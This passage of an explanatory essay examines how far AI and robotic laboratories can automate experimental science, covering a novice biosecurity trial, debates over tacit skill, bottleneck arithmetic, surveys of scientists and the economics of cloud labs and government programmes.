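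AutoDNA, a newer laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes requests in ordinary language, and its AI agents plan and run the molecular biology experiments. According to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA simulates its instrument commands before running them, which can catch an instruction to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument yet. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, which need more care.

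Most of these interruptions are ordinary mechanical faults, many of which engineers can remove one at a time, and none of them shows that a skill is impossible to automate. But each new instrument or material brings faults that the engineers haven't seen, so a laboratory that keeps changing what it does will keep needing someone who can diagnose them.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best controlled evidence on laboratory skill comes from biosecurity research, where the worry is that AI could give untrained people dangerous abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks, including pipetting, growing human cells and assembling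 DNA. They received safety training but no protocols or teaching. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and the leading language models of the time.

The main measure was how many people finished a core sequence of three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

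| | Language models and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Median prediction | 27% | 12% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The virologists among the forecasters were the least accurate, with median predictions of 40 and 30 per cent, perhaps because people who know a craft well forget how hard it was to learn.

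The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the models. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the researchers had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with a model also got further through nearly every procedure. However, the organisers supplied the materials and equipment, which made the work easier than setting up a laboratory from scratch.

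In the cell-growing task, more than half of the internet-only group learned sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells, which is some evidence against the view that hand skill needs a teacher. Specialists had expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn these skills from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they learned the skills better by watching than by reading.

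People also failed for reasons other than lack of skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA-assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, a step done on a computer rather than at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) went on to succeed. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people took a correct plan to the bench, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

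Much of the failure that looked like clumsiness therefore began with bad planning, often based on a model's advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed. On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without them, and that the models alone often did better still.

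Nobody appears to have published a bench trial of this size with 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7 per cent of people with a model to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate AI's effect outside the study.

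### Why biosecurity experts disagree

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI leaves the skill barrier largely in place. A novice cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment, reagents and water. Ouagrham-Gormley points to a Soviet weapons factory that received detailed protocols and samples and still needed five years to make the product. The designers had to work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to the site took three further years. Some of the necessary knowledge was held collectively by teams and was lost when they split up.

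Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security, because language models can put into words much of what people call tacit. According to a Belfer Center assessment, models will likewise probably substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Jia and colleagues add that basic bench skills are common and quick to learn, and that a harmful project might not need rarer expertise.

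These positions conflict less than they seem, because Ouagrham-Gormley considers an entire weapons programme, while Jia and colleagues consider the simplest route to harm. The demands of ordinary science are closer to those Ouagrham-Gormley describes. A research laboratory has to get reliable results from procedures nobody has tried before, so it cannot limit itself to the easy ones.

Automated laboratories change the argument because their users may not need to handle anything themselves. People send experiments to a cloud laboratory over the internet and get data back. Turner argues that systems like AutoDNA reduce the practical skill their users need, which could widen access to both useful research and risky work. James Zou, in a commentary that Turner quotes, therefore wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. But the AutoDNA study did not test whether novices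 could do dangerous work with the system, and the staff still supplied the skill that users lacked. A cloud laboratory still needs skilled people, but a small number of them can serve many users.

### Robots that avoid the skill or learn it

A robot can get the same result as a person without moving like one. Someone using a pipette has to judge its angle, depth and speed, which affect how much liquid comes out. An acoustic dispenser instead fires a pulse of sound into a well from below, throwing a tiny droplet up into an upside-down plate above. No tip touches the liquid, so most pipetting technique becomes irrelevant. Similarly, using a banister rail meant that the laser builders no longer needed a skilled machinist. In both cases, though, someone first had to understand the task well enough to know which parts of the usual method were unnecessary.

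Other work aims to make robots easier to teach. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, from August 2026, lets an AI agent learn to use an unfamiliar instrument. If this works across many makes of equipment, it would make instruments easier to connect, which is a problem Ginkgo's Jason Kelly described.

In *Self-Building Labs* (October 2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Toronto had AI agents work out which abilities a laboratory lacked for a planned experiment and then develop them. The agents built a virtual copy of the equipment from images and documents, wrote the control software, and practised each operation in simulation before trying it on the real machines. They kept the skills that worked and recorded the conditions under which a robot could reuse them.

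The group tested this by making cadmium sulphide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. The experiment used 96 small reaction wells and 19 robotic stages, and included eight hours at 60°C. The robot relied on force and torque sensors to insert parts into tight spaces, because its cameras and calibration were not accurate enough. A person would do this by feel, using a bodily skill that is hard to write down.

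This is good evidence that some bodily skill can be automated without anyone describing it first. It is weaker evidence that people will soon be unnecessary, because researchers set the goals, settled uncertainties and approved the plans before the robots carried them out. Bai and colleagues have yet to test whether reusing skills reduces engineering work and human intervention, and they say that other laboratories would need to check any shared skill locally. The laser builders had the same difficulty when an exact copy failed to work.

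The failures that remain in automated laboratories can be simple ones. A person in the room can pick up a dropped vial in a few seconds without training, but this was the most demanding of three faults staged in a November 2026 study of remote repair by Wu and colleagues. Volunteers steered a robot arm with a three-dimensional mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist, and to retrieve the vial they had to tilt the arm and control all six directions of movement. They tended to finish sooner when tilting had its own buttons than when one knob controlled everything, though there were too few operators for a firm conclusion.

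### Who will know what went wrong

If people mainly supervise laboratory robots, they may need less practice with a pipette but more skill at diagnosing problems. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) tested this outside science by having people respond to robots' written requests for help. When language models wrote the requests, experts solved the problem in 73.9 per cent of trials and novices in 57.5 per cent. Clearer requests might narrow the gap, but a robot can request help only with problems it has detected. A contaminated sample may not trigger an alarm, so someone has to notice that the data look odd.

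AI may take over some of that noticing. Failed experiments and ambiguous images are common in everyday lab work, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks that test whether agents can interpret raw results. A model that interpreted such results well would need fewer people to check its work, but those people would mostly see the hardest cases.

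Nobody has shown how much bench experience a good supervisor needs. Hong and colleagues admitted only beginners to their trial, so it cannot show whether a month or five years at the bench would have helped people catch the models' errors. A short course could teach the manual techniques if the estimates by Jia and colleagues are right, and many students already learn them at university or in competitions. Diagnosing undocumented failures is harder to teach without years of the routine work that robots are now taking over.

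Future supervisors could get some of this experience by repairing robots and investigating why each breakdown happened. However, they would see few ordinary successes and might not learn what a normal experiment looks like. A laboratory could also keep a manual bench where trainees repeat some of the robots' experiments and explain any differences, or it could send trainees to work beside experienced people elsewhere, as the laser builders did. Either would take time away from producing results, so a laboratory competing on output has little reason to do it unless its funders require it.

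## How far time and cost limit automated experiments

Slow experiments limit the pace of science, but they protect scientists' jobs only if a person has to do something during or between runs. Many experimentalists cite this slowness as a reason to doubt that machines will take over the laboratory, since no amount of intelligence makes cells divide faster. However, the robot Adam's yeast cultures typically grew for four days unattended.

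Cost can protect jobs more directly, because a laboratory has little reason to buy a robot for a task that a technician does more cheaply, even if the robot does it well.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose physical work takes up 40 per cent of a project, and reading, planning, analysis and writing take up the other 60. If each stage has to wait for the one before, the overall gain is the original time divided by whatever time is left:

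| Physical work (40%) | Everything else (60%) | Time left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 times faster | 40% + 3% = 43% | 2.3 times |
| Unchanged | Instant | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Takes half as long | 20 times faster | 20% + 3% = 23% | 4.3 times |

Speeding up one part of a project can save no more time than that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Once AI has made the thinking 20 times faster, making it instant barely speeds up the project, while halving the time spent on physical work nearly doubles the project's speed.

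In the first row, physical work rises from 40 to 93 per cent of the project's time. The laboratory depends more on people if they do that work, because everything else has to wait for it to be done. If robots do it, the project may be just as slow and employ hardly anybody.

### Five days of incubation in a six-month campaign

GPT-5's six-month search for a cheaper protein-making mixture at Ginkgo shows how little of a project's time the biology can take. The robots generally incubated each plate for 20 hours, so six rounds would need five days if all the plates in a round ran at once. Even at 30 hours, the longest incubation when the laboratory was busy, they would need seven and a half days.

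Smith and colleagues give no timetable for the rest, but their plate counts are a clue. The first three rounds used 242 plates and took about four months, while the last three used 238 and took two. Incubation times can't account for a difference that large. Most of the staff's changes to the materials came before the fourth round, and some of them took a long time. An outside company had to produce the DNA, and people had to make the extract by growing bacteria in fermenters, washing and freezing them, breaking them open and spinning out the debris.

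The paper credits eight people with preparing extract, five with making stock solutions and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Such work probably caused much of the delay, and better automation could shorten it. A second campaign on the same reaction could start with the improved materials and should go faster. A different reaction would have its own problems with ingredients that clog or settle.

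### How many experiments a discovery needs

AI could also speed up physical work by reducing the number of experiments needed. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, that some fields lack data, that some systems are too chaotic to predict and that people and their institutions slow things down. But Amodei treats only physical laws as an absolute limit. A very capable AI could find ways around many of the other limits, for example by inventing a cell-culture test that replaces an animal experiment, or by helping to improve how clinical trials work. Amodei therefore expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

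That forecast still allows for years of experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, thinks a superintelligence would need far less evidence than people do. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he suggests that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam might hypothesize general relativity by the third frame of video.

This argument has some merit. Scientists often overlook what their data already contain, and an AI system that considered more explanations would waste fewer experiments. But a system that forms a hypothesis doesn't yet know whether it is true. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A person or a machine has to make another measurement, as with A-Lab's oxide of lead, tin and antimony.

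In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in real settings, where safety and cost limit the speed of progress. Developers of driverless cars, for instance, had to gather experience on real roads in stages. The argument applies most strongly to medicine, where some side effects take a long time to appear, and much less to a catalyst that a robot can test in an hour.

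The available measurements cover only how many experiments software saves when it searches for a good recipe. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), Adesiji and colleagues at Boston University reviewed published comparisons and found a median sixfold reduction in the number of experiments. The reduction tended to be larger when there were more variables. The software was usually compared with random sampling or a similarly uninformed plan. An experienced chemist would do better than that, so the reduction compared with a chemist is probably smaller.

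If a sixfold saving held for all the physical work in the example above, the project would run about ten times faster. But running fewer experiments does not always take less time. Suppose a laboratory could test 600 mixtures together in one 20-hour batch. If software needed only 100 tests, but each choice depended on the previous result, the tests would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Running them ten at a time would take just over eight days. Ginkgo's robots ran thousands of mixtures in each round, which used more material but kept the number of rounds down to six.

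AI can also use the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that even where physical experiments set the pace, an AI system can design a better next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match.

Economists apply the bottleneck argument to whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. As automated tasks become cheap, a larger share of spending goes to tasks that aren't automated. In a laboratory, this could raise the pay of people who can repair a robot or explain a strange result, for as long as machines can't do those jobs.

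In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu left revolutionary changes to science out of his estimate of AI's economic effects because he thought they were unlikely within ten years. AI has already transformed mathematics, well within that period. But mathematicians rarely have to wait for physical work, so mathematics is a poor guide to how fast chemistry or biology will change.

### What scientists report

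Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection.

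The survey relied on respondents' own impressions, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog could also have other causes. Still, if AI has so far mainly helped with desk work, one would expect a shift towards physical work.

Checking AI's output takes up part of the time it saves. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, but to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

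When ideas are easy to generate, choosing among them also becomes more important. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI agents must choose among ideas long before any reach a laboratory, because each simulation and each round of debate between agents costs money too. It proposes weighing an idea's plausibility and cost against how much a result would reduce uncertainty. This extends the logic of Bayesian optimisation from picking the next recipe to picking the next idea, and software could do much of this selection.

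Usage records match the survey's findings on where AI helps. Economists classified about 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing. They used it less for generating ideas and collecting data, which researchers in an accompanying survey ranked as most important. The economists also had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth of tasks, which included most of the physical ones.

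Anthropic's team then modelled how much AI could speed up research. In the model, AI's present abilities would roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions, and the team did not offer them as forecasts. They also describe fields with little physical work. By the simple calculation above, a sixteenfold gain is possible only if physical work takes up about 6 per cent of the time or less.

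In a survey for Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, 98 per cent of scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey had 250 respondents, who imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are expectations, and provide little evidence about jobs. A scientist might expect AI to halve the wait for a discovery and also expect the laboratory to hire more people to test the AI's ideas.

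In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a widely publicised 2024 study whose author had been a doctoral student there. The study had reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials.

### Why earlier laboratory companies struggled

James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

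The cost of an automated experiment depends heavily on how much a laboratory uses its robots. Suppose a robotic line costs $1 million a year to own and maintain. Excluding reagents, each experiment costs $1,000 if the line runs 1,000 a year, but only $10 if it runs 100,000. A technician is therefore often cheaper for a procedure that a laboratory needs only a few times, and much exploratory research consists of such procedures.

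Cloud laboratories try to solve this problem by sharing robots among many customers. One such business, Emerald Cloud Lab, was founded in California in 2010, and in 2021 Carnegie Mellon University announced a $40 million laboratory built on its system. Transcriptic, which began offering a similar service soon after Emerald was founded, became part of Strateos in 2019 and helped Eli Lilly set up a robotic laboratory in San Diego. Yet Jason Kelly estimates that nearly all laboratory work still happens at the bench.

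A busy shared laboratory spreads its costs over more experiments, but the experiments have to queue. This happened on a small scale at Ginkgo, where plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to ten extra hours because other work was using the machines.

Zymergen, a California company founded in 2013, used robots and machine learning to engineer microbes that would make new materials. It raised about $500 million when it went public in April 2021. Its first product was Hyaline, a transparent film for foldable phones and other screens. That August, the company announced that it expected no product revenue that year and hardly any the next. Some customers had technical problems using the film in their manufacturing, and the market was smaller than Zymergen had thought. Its shares lost more than two-thirds of their value in a day. Ginkgo bought the company in 2022, and Zymergen filed for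 bankruptcy the following year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later penalised it for misleading investors about Hyaline's prospects.

Zymergen could run many experiments, but it could not learn from them whether a phone maker could use the film or would want enough of it. The company would have met the same obstacles sooner with a faster laboratory.

Today's companies can reasonably argue that some conditions have changed. Earlier cloud laboratories depended on scientists willing to turn their work into precise commands, but an AI agent can produce enough commands to keep the robots busy. Smith and colleagues also say that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, are the main cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. If so, companies can run more experiments without hiring proportionally more people. That helps with the cost of running experiments, but it doesn't ensure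 that customers will buy the product.

### Public programmes and Amazon's test

Governments can pay for equipment that has no immediate customer. The US Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Its head, Darío Gil, has also spoken of accelerating research a hundredfold (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). In the example above, faster thinking alone is enough to double the speed of a project. A hundredfold speedup would require all the work, including the physical work, to fit into 1 per cent of the original time.

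By June 2026 the Genesis Mission had attracted more than 5,000 proposals, and the Department of Energy had agreed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, including 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total. Several of those 12 are mainly computational, such as a digital copy of a fusion machine and faster calculations in particle physics. Others are closer to a self-driving laboratory. SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, will lead a project that connects AI reasoning directly to experiments on catalysts, and Lila Sciences has won three of the programme's smaller awards.

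Funding for Genesis is also in dispute. Gil told Axios that the programme will last only if Congress spends more on research. Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, supports Genesis but has warned that wider cuts will hurt it. The American Institute of Physics reports that she pointed to cancelled grants, dismissed scientists and a proposed 7 per cent cut to the department's Office of Science. Gil has rejected reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis. The dispute matters for automated experiments because national laboratories need staff to build and maintain the equipment. Rob Neely of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says in the laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific* that the programme adds to existing methods and will not "necessarily replace" them.

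China has backed similar work. In 2023, a group at the University of Science and Technology of China reported that its robotic "AI chemist" had made an oxygen-producing catalyst from Martian meteorites. Using simulations and robotic experiments, the system took weeks to identify the most promising of about 3.76 million possible compositions. The group estimated that a person would need 2,000 years, which works out to testing every composition at a rate of about five a day. No competent chemist would search that way. The work does show that a robot can prepare and test catalysts from unfamiliar raw material with little human help, which would be valuable on Mars. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 puts science first among the areas it covers, and calls for AI models for research and smarter scientific facilities.

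Amazon's new programme tries to address the problem that ruined Zymergen. On 1 December 2026, the company announced Amazon Discovery Labs, which commits up to $100 million to research with Lila's AI and robots. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) lists four initial problems: cooling for data centres, lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport, heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers. Amazon will count a material as a discovery only when it works outside the laboratory. A coolant, for example, must stay stable at the scale of a full data centre.

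Amazon is well placed to apply this test because it owns the data centres and packaging lines where it would use the materials. It also plans to offer the technology to other companies in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *«أمازون» تستثمر 100 مليون دولار لتسريع اكتشاف المواد بالذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات* (2026). Those companies would need their own ways to find out whether a promising material is cheap enough to make and lasts long enough to use. Robots could run some of those trials, but testing how a coolant holds up over a year takes a year unless someone finds a reliable way to age it faster.
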